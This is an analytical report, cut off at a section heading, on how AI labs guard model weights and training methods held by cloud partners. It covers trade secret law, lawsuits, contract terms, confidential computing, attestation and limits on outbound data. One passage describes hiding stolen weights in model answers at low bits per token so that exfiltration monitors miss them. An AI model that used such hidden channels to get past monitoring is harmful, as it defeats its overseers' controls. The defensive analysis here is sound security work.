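The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, defines a trade secret very similarly. The most important difference for AI is that the Directive covers "infringing goods", whose design, functioning or production benefits significantly from a misused secret. A court can order a company to withdraw such goods from the market or destroy them. A model trained with a stolen recipe fits the idea well, although it is unsettled whether a model that customers reach over the internet counts as a "good". The DTSA has no such category, so a US plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction against the model.

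In the EU, reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, is lawful if the person has the product lawfully and is under no valid duty to refrain from studying it. The DTSA's text has no such condition, so in the United States a contractual ban on reverse engineering may give the lab only a contract claim. A US court can award additional damages of up to twice the compensation if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, while the EU directive provides for compensation only.

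### What a partner may lawfully do

A licensee that stays within its licence does not misappropriate a trade secret, because the owner has consented to the use. If Mustafa Suleyman studied OpenAI's algorithms while Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's research, OpenAI had no trade secret claim over his reading them. A dispute would be about whether Microsoft had used the methods for something the licence didn't cover. Consent can also be implied. If a lab knows that its partner is using a method in a competing product and doesn't object for two years, it may find it hard to argue later that it never agreed.

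Under the DTSA, the "owner" of a secret includes someone who holds a licence to it. Microsoft itself could therefore perhaps sue thieves who took OpenAI's weights from a Microsoft data centre. A licensee might also argue that, as an owner, it can't misappropriate the secret. That argument looks weak for a partner that agreed to limits on use, because the definition of misappropriation includes breaking such limits.

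Independent development is a complete defense to a misappropriation claim. If a partner's own researchers discover the lab's method through their own experiments, the partner may use the method and publish it, which would end its secrecy. The partner needs evidence of how it made the discovery, such as dated records from a clean-room project.

Reverse engineering is also a defence under the DTSA, but it is a stronger defence for a company that bought a product than for one that hosts a model. A cloud company has the weights only because the lab delivered them for a stated purpose, and inspecting them for another purpose would break its promise to the lab. Distillation is less clear, because a model's answers aren't secret from the customer who paid for them. Training another model on those answers may therefore break the terms of service without being misappropriation.

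### Contract terms that preserve or lose a secret

A confidentiality agreement is good evidence of reasonable measures, but it can set an end date for protection. Suppose a lab and a cloud company sign a five-year agreement in 2026, and the lab explains a training method in 2030. If the five years run from the signature, the cloud company may use the method freely from 2031. If they run from each disclosure, it must wait until 2035. Some US courts have held that letting the duty of confidentiality expire weakens the owner's claim to the secret against everyone. A safer term makes the duty last as long as the information remains a trade secret.

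Many agreements protect only information that the owner marks as confidential. For anything said aloud, the owner may have to send written confirmation within a few weeks. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a small company explained its disk-drive technology to Compaq and Seagate but lost its claims over that information because it hadn't confirmed the conversations in writing within the 20 days set by the contract. Such requirements are poorly suited to joint work, because engineers who debug a training run together are very unlikely to send a letter about what they discussed. A lab can instead ask for a term that protects anything a reasonable person would recognise as confidential.

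A field-of-use limit sets the purposes for which a partner may use the information. The compute thresholds in Microsoft's October 2025 agreement were one such limit. The more precisely a contract defines the permitted field, the easier it is to prove that a partner went outside it. A permitted purpose such as "to improve the partner's services" could cover almost anything, including building a competing model.

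A **residuals clause** can undo much of this. It lets staff who had legitimate access to confidential information use whatever they remember of it, usually on condition that they didn't memorise it on purpose. An engineer who joined the cloud company's own model team could tell the team about the lab's failed shortcut, and the lab would have consented in advance. The clause poses little risk to weights, since nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, but it leaves training recipes and failed experiments exposed.

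Partners have a fair reason to want a residuals clause. A company with thousands of engineers can't prove where each idea came from, and without the clause it risks a lawsuit whenever one of them changes projects. A compromise would exclude training methods and everyone on the clean team from the clause, or allow staff to use what they remember but not to pass it on. The companies haven't disclosed whether the main AI partnerships include residuals clauses. For research methods, this is probably the most important unknown term in these contracts.

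Joint work can also leave it unclear who owns the result. Suppose engineers from a lab and a chip company discover together that a certain kind of layer works well at four bits per weight. If the contract doesn't cover ownership, both companies may own the discovery, and each could probably use it without the other's permission. Contracts often give the lab ownership of improvements to its models and the chip company ownership of improvements to its chips. This discovery improves both, so the contract also needs to specify what each company may do with the other's share.

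If a partner sublicenses the technology, people the lab has never dealt with will hold the lab's secrets. The lab may have no contract with them, but the DTSA also covers secrets "derived from or through" someone who owed the lab a duty. To use that rule, the lab has to show that the new holder knew, or had reason to know, where the information came from.

A change of control at a partner can give a rival access to the lab's secret without any new disclosure. When one company buys another's shares, the purchased company normally keeps its contracts, including its licences. A lab that wants to end a partner's access if a competitor buys the partner must write this into the original contract.

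### An investor accused of using what it saw

The closest precedent for an AI lab and its cloud investor is the dispute between Boeing and Zunum Aero, a start-up developing hybrid-electric aircraft. Boeing invested in Zunum and received confidential information as an investor. A 2017 letter on Boeing's investor rights allowed it to use the information only to manage the investment. Boeing also had its own hybrid-electric programme. Zunum sued in 2020, alleging that Boeing had used the information in that programme and had disclosed some of it to others, including the French engine maker Safran, a potential investor in Zunum.

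According to *Zunum Aero, Inc. v. The Boeing Company* (Judges Koh and Bade, 2026), a jury found in May 2024 that Boeing had misappropriated 11 of the 19 alleged trade secrets put before it. The jury also found that Boeing had breached one of two contracts and interfered with Zunum's prospects of a deal with Safran. It awarded $67.08 million for Zunum's losses on the trade secrets, $14.15 million for Boeing's gains and $11.56 million for the interference, or about $92.8 million in total. It added nothing for the breach of contract, so that Boeing wouldn't pay twice for the same harm. The jury also found that Zunum had failed to avoid $20.82 million of its losses, according to ch-aviation's *US judge reverses 72mn award in Boeing Zunum Aero case*. This probably explains why press reports give the award as $72 million.

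The trial judge then threw out the verdict, finding Zunum's evidence too speculative. The appeals court restored it in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit's *Zunum Aero, Inc. v. The Boeing Company* (2025) is useful because the judges went through the evidence on each point Zunum had to prove:

- **What the secrets were.** Zunum's witnesses went through a numbered list of secrets, explained each one and showed examples. Zunum didn't have to define the exact boundaries of each.
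- **That they had value because others didn't know them.** Technical experts testified to this, and Boeing's employees had discussed how hard it would be to replicate Zunum's technology.
- **That Boeing used them.** The experts pointed to similarities between the two companies' designs, data, methods and business strategies. Internal messages suggested that Boeing had intended to change its own designs to include some of Zunum's information.
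- **That the misuse caused harm.** The jury could reasonably conclude that Zunum had lost its competitive advantage, and with it future investment and partnerships.

Boeing's own documents supported the second and third points. Zunum obtained them through discovery, the process in which American courts make each side hand over relevant records before trial. A lab that suspected its cloud partner of misusing its secrets would need similar documents, and would have to persuade a judge to let the case reach discovery before it saw any.

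Zunum had suggested that two of Boeing's patents came from Zunum's designs, but the trial judge ruled that Boeing's people were the sole inventors. Zunum still won its trade secret claim because it had many other grounds for it. An AI company could likewise write all its own code and make real discoveries, and still misuse a partner's secrets elsewhere in the same project.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 26 August 2026 (IPWatchdog, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing’s Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss*, 2026). It must go back to a different trial judge because an account belonging to the first judge's wife bought Boeing shares twice during the lawsuit and he didn't promptly tell the parties. The 2025 decision isn't binding precedent, and it applied Washington's trade secret law, not the DTSA. The appeals judges decided only that the jury could reasonably have reached its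 verdict, not that they would have reached it themselves.

### A prospective buyer and a customer

A company can also learn a rival's secrets while considering whether to buy it. The oil refiner Phillips 66 began talks in late 2017 with Propel Fuels, a Californian company that sells renewable fuels. Propel shared its business model, sales data and fuel technology under a confidentiality agreement, according to Mondaq's *Massive $604.9 Million Verdict in Landmark Trade Secret Case*. The talks ended in August 2018 without a deal. Propel sued in 2022, alleging that Phillips 66 had misused this information during and after due diligence, the inspection a buyer makes before a purchase, and had used it to launch its own renewable fuels business.

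In October 2024 a jury awarded Propel $604.9 million and found that the misappropriation was wilful. Propel then asked for another $1.2 billion in exemplary damages, which punish a defendant. The judge said this "would go too far" and added $195 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge awards $195M in punitive damages against Phillips 66*. With interest, the judgment of August 2025 came to $833 million. Phillips 66 denies wrongdoing and appealed in November 2025. The judgment grows by 10% a year until the company pays or wins its appeal. These figures come from *Contingencies and Commitments*, a note in the annual report that Phillips 66 filed in February 2026.

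As in the Zunum case, both sides agreed that the defendant had received information lawfully, so Propel had to prove that Phillips 66 used it for something other than evaluating the deal. Some of the information was not about engineering. Labs regularly show sales figures and plans to cloud companies considering an investment, so a claim like Propel's could cover information that would never help anyone train a model.

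The most recent verdict, for $116.9 million, was against a customer sued by its supplier. Aerosonic, which makes probes that measure air pressure around an aircraft, sold some to the air taxi company Joby and gave it drawings, test reports and wind-tunnel data under a confidentiality agreement signed in 2021. In 2022 Joby asked to buy the rights to the design, but Aerosonic refused, and Joby then made its own probes. Aerosonic argued that this took Joby about two years and would have taken around ten without Aerosonic's secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joby Aviation hit with $116.9-million verdict in trade secrets lawsuit* (2026). Aerosonic also pointed to an unusual shape on Joby's probe that matched one in its own confidential drawings.

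On 2 October 2026 a Florida jury awarded Aerosonic about $116.9 million against Joby. AVweb's *Joby Hit With $116.9 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* divides the award into $68.6 million for breach of the agreement, $29.9 million for misappropriation and $18.3 million in exemplary damages. The jury therefore awarded Aerosonic more under the contract than under trade secret law. Joby says it developed its probes independently and has asked the court to overturn the verdict.

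Before the trial, the court had accepted that Joby might have used the secrets by reverse-engineering the probes it bought. Reverse engineering is still lawful in general, but a customer that has the maker's confidential drawings will struggle to show that it learned everything from the product.

### How courts have handled AI secrets

In the main criminal case about AI secrets, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice, while at Google he had uploaded thousands of pages about the company's AI chips, and the systems that connect and manage them, to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. For the espionage counts, the statute, as reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property,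 required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

The verdict shows that a jury will accept details of AI chips and data-centre systems as trade secrets, but it's a poor guide to disputes between partners. Copying the files without permission was itself the crime, so prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had built a chip from them. An embedded engineer has permission to read such files and might never copy any.

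xAI v. OpenAI was about whether a company is responsible for what its recruits bring with them. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, alleged that OpenAI had hired eight of its people in 2025 to get its secrets. One of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal account. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the lawsuit in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). The complaint did not show that OpenAI had received the code, used it or asked anyone to take it.

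An early win in court had made xAI's case harder. xAI had obtained an order that barred Li from working at OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's information, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that because Li never started work, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used what he took. California law also rejects the theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which a court may assume that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

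Judge Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it again. She ruled that asking a new employee to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A lab suing a partner would have an easier start, since it could use its own records to show that the partner had received the secret. But under California's rule, the lab could not prove misuse just by showing that one of the partner's employees had moved from the team that runs the lab's model to the team that builds a competing one.

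Beck Reed Riden argue that proving use is perhaps even harder than proving a company's involvement, because nobody can trace one stolen file through a training run to a particular ability of the finished model. They suggest using indirect evidence, and cite a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a WeRide engineer left. An expert testified that the competitor couldn't have developed them independently in that time, and the judge granted an injunction.

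Fast development is weaker evidence of misappropriation in AI. If a lab quoted Suleyman's six-month claim against Microsoft, Microsoft could point to DeepSeek's published work and to the stronger models of companies with no licence. To rebut this, the lab would need evidence that no public paper explains, such as the same unusual setting in both training recipes.

No lab is publicly known to have sued its cloud partner over trade secrets. Microsoft threatened to sue OpenAI in 2026, but over its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of good behaviour, because large companies often settle disputes in private arbitration and a lab may be reluctant to sue the company that runs its models.

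### What a court can and can't repair

Under the DTSA, a court can award the owner's losses plus any further gains the defendant made from the secret, or a reasonable royalty instead. Awards that are large for most companies are small for this industry. The $833 million Propel judgment equals about 17 days of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Damages on that scale would only modestly deter a cloud company that expects a competing model to earn many billions, although the risk of its internal messages coming out at trial might deter it more.

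An injunction can do more against a known partner. A court can order the partner to delete files, stop using a method and let an outsider check that it has complied. The court could probably also order it to stop selling a model built with the secret, but a judge may hesitate if thousands of businesses depend on that model. In exceptional circumstances, the DTSA lets the court allow continued use in return for a royalty.

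Court orders protecting a trade secret work badly once a model's weights are public. A judge can punish whoever published them and order websites within the court's reach to remove them, but people in other countries will already have copies. Someone who downloads the weights after they have become common knowledge may not be misappropriating anything, because the weights are no longer secret.

Courts can do even less about what engineers know. Under the DTSA, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on that job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". A judge could keep an engineer off a training project if her messages showed that she planned to use the lab's recipe there, but without such messages the lab would have little evidence to offer.

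Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Zunum sued in 2020 and was still in court in August 2026. Phillips 66's talks with Propel ended in 2018, and its appeal began seven years later. A lab can ask for a temporary injunction at the start, but it must show that it will probably win, and it won't yet have the partner's documents from discovery. By the time of a final judgment, the partner could have used the lab's method in several generations of models.

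## Security controls, audits and the end of access

A lawsuit against a partner can take years, but a lab that controls the decryption key to its model can cut off the partner's copy much sooner. Whether the lab has that control depends on what the two companies agree to and build before the partner receives anything.

### From approval to deletion

Suppose a lab lets a cloud company run a new model for its customers. The table lists a contract term for each stage of the company's access and a technical measure that would enforce the term. The table is illustrative because the real contracts are mostly secret.

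| Stage | Contract term | Technical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Names the model, the permitted purpose, the sites and the staff | The lab's key server recognises only approved software and machines |
| Delivery | Bars any copy the service doesn't need | The lab sends an encrypted file and registers each copy |
| Use | Allows serving, but no inspection, fine-tuning or distillation | Protected hardware runs only the agreed program |
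| Logging | Requires the partner to keep access records and share them | Records go to the lab as the system writes them |
| Inspection | Lets the lab or an outside auditor check sites, records and staff lists | The auditor compares the hardware's signed reports with the register |
| Renewal | Ends permission on a set date unless the lab extends it | Keys and certificates expire |
| Revocation | Lists the triggers, such as a breach or a change of owner, and a deadline | The key server refuses new requests and the machines restart |
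| Return or destruction | Requires a signed statement that covers backups | The lab destroys the keys and the partner wipes its storage |

An auditor can't call a use improper without knowing what purpose the lab approved. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* allows a contractor to use Anthropic's confidential information only to provide services to Anthropic. A cloud company would need a longer list of permitted uses because it also has to bill customers, plan capacity and repair its own software.

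If access continues until someone objects, an engineer may keep it long after the project ends. An expiry date requires the partner to request access again, but it can take a service offline when someone forgets to renew a certificate. The partner will probably want a grace period, and the lab should keep it short.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on disk and as they cross a network. But a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so they must be readable in memory. *Security Model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere, acknowledges that without further protection, the company supplying the machines can read anything in their memory.

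Confidential computing lets a program decrypt the weights inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could use it to run a model in a partner's data centre. In simplified form:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and architecture and puts the file in the partner's storage. The key stays on a separate key server.
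2. The lab and the partner agree on a small program, the loader, that will decrypt and run the model. Both read its source code, and each builds the program independently to check that the results match.
3. The partner starts the loader on a protected machine. The hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts and signs the result. This signed report is the attestation, and it includes a public key that the loader has just created.
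4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this loader can open.
5. The loader decrypts the weights, runs the model on the AI chips and releases only the answers.

The loss of speed can be small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal inference performance, although that is a vendor's figure for its best case. The protection may hinder engineers more than customers, because it switches off the debugging tools and performance counters engineers use to find slow operations. The partner's engineers would have to tune the chips on a public model or leave the private one to the lab's staff. This would slow their work, but it would also stop them from learning the private model's architecture by measuring its performance.

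A partner that can't read a model's weights may still be able to read its answers. In one version of the design, the partner decrypts each customer's prompt before passing it to the loader, and sees the answer on the way back. The partner could then collect these answers for distillation. To prevent this, the customer's own software has to encrypt the prompt so that only the loader can decrypt it.

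### Who still has to be trusted

Both companies need to build the loader from the agreed source code and compare the results, because a partner that built it alone could add code that copies the weights.

Attestation depends on the hardware's manufacturer. Nvidia puts a private signing key into each of its Blackwell chips during manufacture, and its online service checks the signed reports. Anyone who extracted such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key has been stolen.

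A lab has less independent evidence of what its host's machines are running when the host also designs the hardware. A lab using Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre gets at least part of that evidence from Nvidia. Amazon designs both its Trainium chips and Nitro, the system that isolates machines in its cloud and can attest to what they run, so on that hardware it would largely be vouching for itself. The protection could still stop a dishonest engineer or an outside hacker, but it would be weaker against an order from Amazon's leadership.

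Putting the key server in the wrong place can defeat all the other security controls. Using the partner's own key-management service is easiest, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the partner could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the lab's administrator account on the partner's cloud could do the same by editing one policy. A lab can instead run a key server on its own premises, but it would then have to build the server securely, keep it online and check every attestation correctly.

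Even when the key server works properly, the running model is vulnerable to bugs in the loader and to attacks by people with physical access to the machine. When a lab fixes a flaw in its loader, it must also remove the old version from the approved list, or an attacker can start that version and receive the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the technology does not cover application flaws or network and storage security outside the protected hardware. An attacker who obtained an unencrypted backup from another building would not need the key.

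In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a draft open standard that lets a model's owner set the conditions for decrypting it and withdraw permission later. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real protected hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to Help Net Security, the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on AI chips, so a lab that passed all 91 tests would know that the software's logic was right, but not that its partner's machines were secure.

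### Which companies use it for frontier models

In June 2025, Anthropic said it was building a system of this kind but was "still early in this work". Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a loader that accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed. Because some AI chips didn't fully support confidential computing, Anthropic planned to rely temporarily on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine between customers. The design therefore still depended on the partner's honesty at the points where the partner could attack it. It isn't publicly known whether Claude now runs this way at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

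Private inference protects customers' prompts from the company that runs the model. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The hardware used for private inference can also keep model weights encrypted until they reach the protected area, as the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes. But a test with prompts doesn't show that OpenAI protects its weights on other companies' machines. Cohere already sells a service meant to keep customers' data from both the cloud provider and Cohere, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

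Hardware is partly why confidential computing has been difficult to use for frontier models. Nvidia's Blackwell systems can protect up to eight chips together, while its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, covers a rack of 72, according to VentureBeat, which helps with models too large for eight chips. But Claude also runs on Amazon's and Google's chips, and a thief could target whichever copy is least protected. No frontier lab is publicly known to have put all its partner-held weights under confidential computing.

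### Limits on outbound data

A lab can also make weights slow to steal by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. The time needed to send out a whole model is

*t = 8Pb / r*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, and *r* is the permitted rate in bits per second. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. They would leave in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit. A thief who first reduced each parameter to four bits would need about 46 days, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats stronger compression as a serious threat to this defence.

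A limit this low is practical because text uses little bandwidth. If a token takes four bytes, a server sending 50 tokens a second to each of 500 users sends only 0.8 megabits a second. But a hundred servers with this limit could each send a different hundredth of the weights, which would cut the 185 days to less than two. The lab therefore also needs a limit for the whole site, and that limit has to rise with the number of customers.

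On a busy site, the lab also has to check what the permitted traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers for hidden data and letting a message out only in reply to a request. The paper reports that Anthropic limits outbound traffic. If Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, as its deputy security chief said in 2025, partners' sites should have these limits too.

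A thief can try to avoid detection by hiding very little data in each response. In tests reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that carried a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. Stealing a 200-character secret would take only about 53,000 tokens, or 213 in each of 250 responses.

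Limits on transferring model weights across a network boundary do little to constrain a partner that is entitled to a copy. The partner already has the weights, and moving them from a serving cluster to a research cluster in the same company may never cross that boundary. A lab could ask for limits on internal transfers too, but the partner's own network staff would normally configure them. Transfer limits remain useful against an outsider who breaks into the partner's systems.

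Bandwidth limits don't protect a training recipe. Ten pages of text contain about 240,000 bits, which can be sent in a quarter of a second even at 1 megabit a second. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some $100 million secrets are only a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A recipe also doesn't need to be on the machine that serves the model, so the limit may never apply to it.

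### What security standards ask of a partner

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, defines the usual scale for protecting weights. Its five security levels are based on the attacker a system could withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL3 against criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Because the levels depend on the attacker rather than on who owns the facility, a lab can't claim SL3 for a model if a partner holds a copy at SL2.

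The RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for SL4 and SL5. The hardware has to resist physical attack, the encryption key has to be created and kept inside the protected area, and someone has to audit and sign the code. A key server in the partner's ordinary cloud service would not meet the condition on the encryption key.

According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought in 2024 that models that interact with the internet could not yet reach the highest security level, SL5, and that the necessary measures could take five years. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, but this is one person's guess, unsupported by published evidence from the labs. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* began to turn SL5 into specific requirements for data centres.

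RAND later created five protection levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, to match its five levels for model weights. It found these insights much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people. The later scheme doesn't prescribe a particular level. For a lab with engineers embedded at a partner, it is more relevant than the scheme for weights, but also harder to audit.

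Labs' own safety frameworks borrow from this work. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection at SL2 to SL4, depending on the danger a model poses. Anthropic's policy has its own security standard, and the 2025 dispute concerned its application to partners' staff. These frameworks bind a partner only if the lab writes the same requirements into the partner's contract.

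California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties, which includes theft by a cloud company's employee. The law doesn't prescribe a RAND security level or confidential computing. "Unreleased" could mean weights that the lab hasn't published, or only those of models that aren't yet on sale. The first reading seems more natural, and it would cover the copies of Claude that cloud companies serve today.

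SB 53 puts these duties on a model's developer, so a company doesn't acquire them simply by hosting a model. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights, but its own MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, so that model wouldn't by itself bring Microsoft under the law.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders. The measures in its 2025 text include encryption, a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and confidential computing where possible. A lab that follows the code should therefore know about every copy at a partner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed, but as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't replace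 a security clause in a hosting contract.

### Who may inspect the partner

A lab could inspect a partner itself, appoint an outside firm to do so or accept a report that the partner commissioned. Cloud companies generally prefer to provide a report, because many customers share their buildings and each would otherwise want to inspect them. A lab that spends tens of billions of dollars has the bargaining power to ask for more, such as the names of everyone authorised to handle its weights.

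It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has obtained such a right. The 33 exhibits to its prospectus include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and a chip lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists no cloud hosting contract among them, and Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. Companies may omit terms that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors, so the absence of an audit clause from the public record doesn't show that the contract lacks one.

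No audit of how a partner handles a frontier lab's weights is publicly known. One relevant review of a cloud partner is public. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group examined Amazon's claims about Nitro, its general cloud system, including the claim that Amazon's operators can't get into customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification, but it didn't cover Amazon's handling of Claude. If Amazon's Bedrock team runs Claude from its own account, as Amazon's documentation has suggested, that team is in the position of Nitro's customer, and rules that keep other Amazon staff out of the account wouldn't keep the Bedrock team out.

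Attestation could allow inspections more often than once a year. Miller describes systems in which an auditor compares the hardware's signed reports with published fingerprints of the source code, while public logs record what ran each day. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't store or leak data. A lab and its partner could use the same method privately, without showing the code to competitors.

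Records that prove which program ran on a machine don't cover every system around it. In 2026 a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and found that someone had used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three companies, and one of them apparently ran all its models on protected hardware, according to Miller. The leak involved prompts rather than weights, and may have come from a breach or misuse. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a company's use of protected hardware as proof that it keeps secrets.

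### Ending access

With a hosted copy, the lab can stop its key server from releasing the key. That prevents new machines from starting the model, but machines already running it can continue because they have the weights in memory and attestation normally happens only at the start. The lab therefore needs a way to force a restart, or a loader that stops unless the key server renews its permission every few hours. Once every running copy has stopped, the encrypted files are useless without the key, though a thief who copied them earlier could keep them in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

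If the partner held readable weights, the lab can't enforce deletion this way. It can demand a signed statement, inspect the known storage and check the access logs, but none of these proves that no other copy exists. A licence may also prevent the lab from revoking access. For example, OpenAI can't withdraw Microsoft's licensed models before 2032 merely because it no longer likes the arrangement.

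Even when a lab is technically able to revoke a partner's access, doing so may cost too much. Cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so cutting off a partner would interrupt sales, and Anthropic would still owe most of its partners for computing power. A lab can make the threat of revocation more believable by arranging to revoke access to one site or one model at a time. It should also rehearse moving customers elsewhere, since a partner has little reason to fear revocation if it knows the lab has nowhere else to send them.

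A lab cannot take back knowledge it has shared. OpenAI's wind-down of research transfers can stop Microsoft from receiving new methods, but Microsoft's engineers will remember the ones they have already learned. The lab can demand its documents back and, if the contract allows, continue to restrict how clean-team members use what they know. Otherwise, it mostly has to wait for the knowledge to go out of date.

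A lab can therefore best protect a method before explaining it. A partner that must run a model at four bits per weight needs to know which layers tolerate that format. It doesn't need to know about the months of failed experiments that led to the answer, so the lab can share the settings alone.

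## What a leak at a partner would cost

No lab or partner has publicly reported a leak of a frontier model's weights from a strategic partner. The closest cases involve smaller suppliers, an old model, or people who used a model without having its files. They still show how long a leak can go unnoticed and how slowly the owner learns of it.

Both depend on who is responsible. An outsider may break into the partner, one of the partner's employees may pass something on, or the partner itself may use the lab's technology for something the contract doesn't allow.

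### An outsider breaks in

Two state-backed groups have broken into Microsoft since it began holding OpenAI's models. In 2023 a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The group used a Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity.

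The Cyber Safety Review Board's official inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department, which had noticed odd activity in its own logs. Microsoft then published a likely explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It admitted to the Board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

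By then Microsoft had disclosed another intrusion. In January 2024 it said that a Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, had been reading some senior managers' email since the previous November, after guessing the password of an old test account. It later said the group had also accessed some of its source code. The Board listed this intrusion among the reasons for its verdict. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that the group had taken messages between Microsoft and federal agencies, and that it was using login details from customers' emails to try to enter those customers' systems.

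Neither Microsoft nor the Board reported any theft of OpenAI's models. Email and model weights are on different systems, so the two intrusions are weak evidence that the attackers could have taken a model. They are better evidence that attackers could obtain a lab's plans and methods, which its engineers may well discuss with a partner by email.

The closest known case to the theft of a hosted copy is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, attackers with stolen internal credentials reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, they got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Inc. Russia reports that the company listed model weights among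 the exposed material. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so these were probably customers' adapted versions and not a frontier lab's secrets.

The owners of the data learned about the leak in stages. Fireworks discovered the earlier breach on 6 October, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), and the later one took place on 24 October. Fireworks told Notion, which makes workplace software, on 2 November. At first the developers thought that only synthetic test data had leaked. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the leak included real customer records, and the final list came two days later, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

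A lab's contract with its partner should therefore require notice as soon as the partner suspects a breach, even if it can't yet say what the thief took. The law requires disclosure only in some cases. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must tell the EU's AI Office within five days about a serious breach that includes the theft of weights. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A partner listed on a US stock exchange has four business days to tell investors once it decides that an incident is material, but a theft that badly damages the lab might not be material to a company as large as Amazon.

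After a break-in, the partner can fix the vulnerability and the lab can replace every key and password the thief might have seen. These steps may be enough if the weights were encrypted and the thief didn't get the key, but nobody can take back a readable copy.

### An employee passes something on

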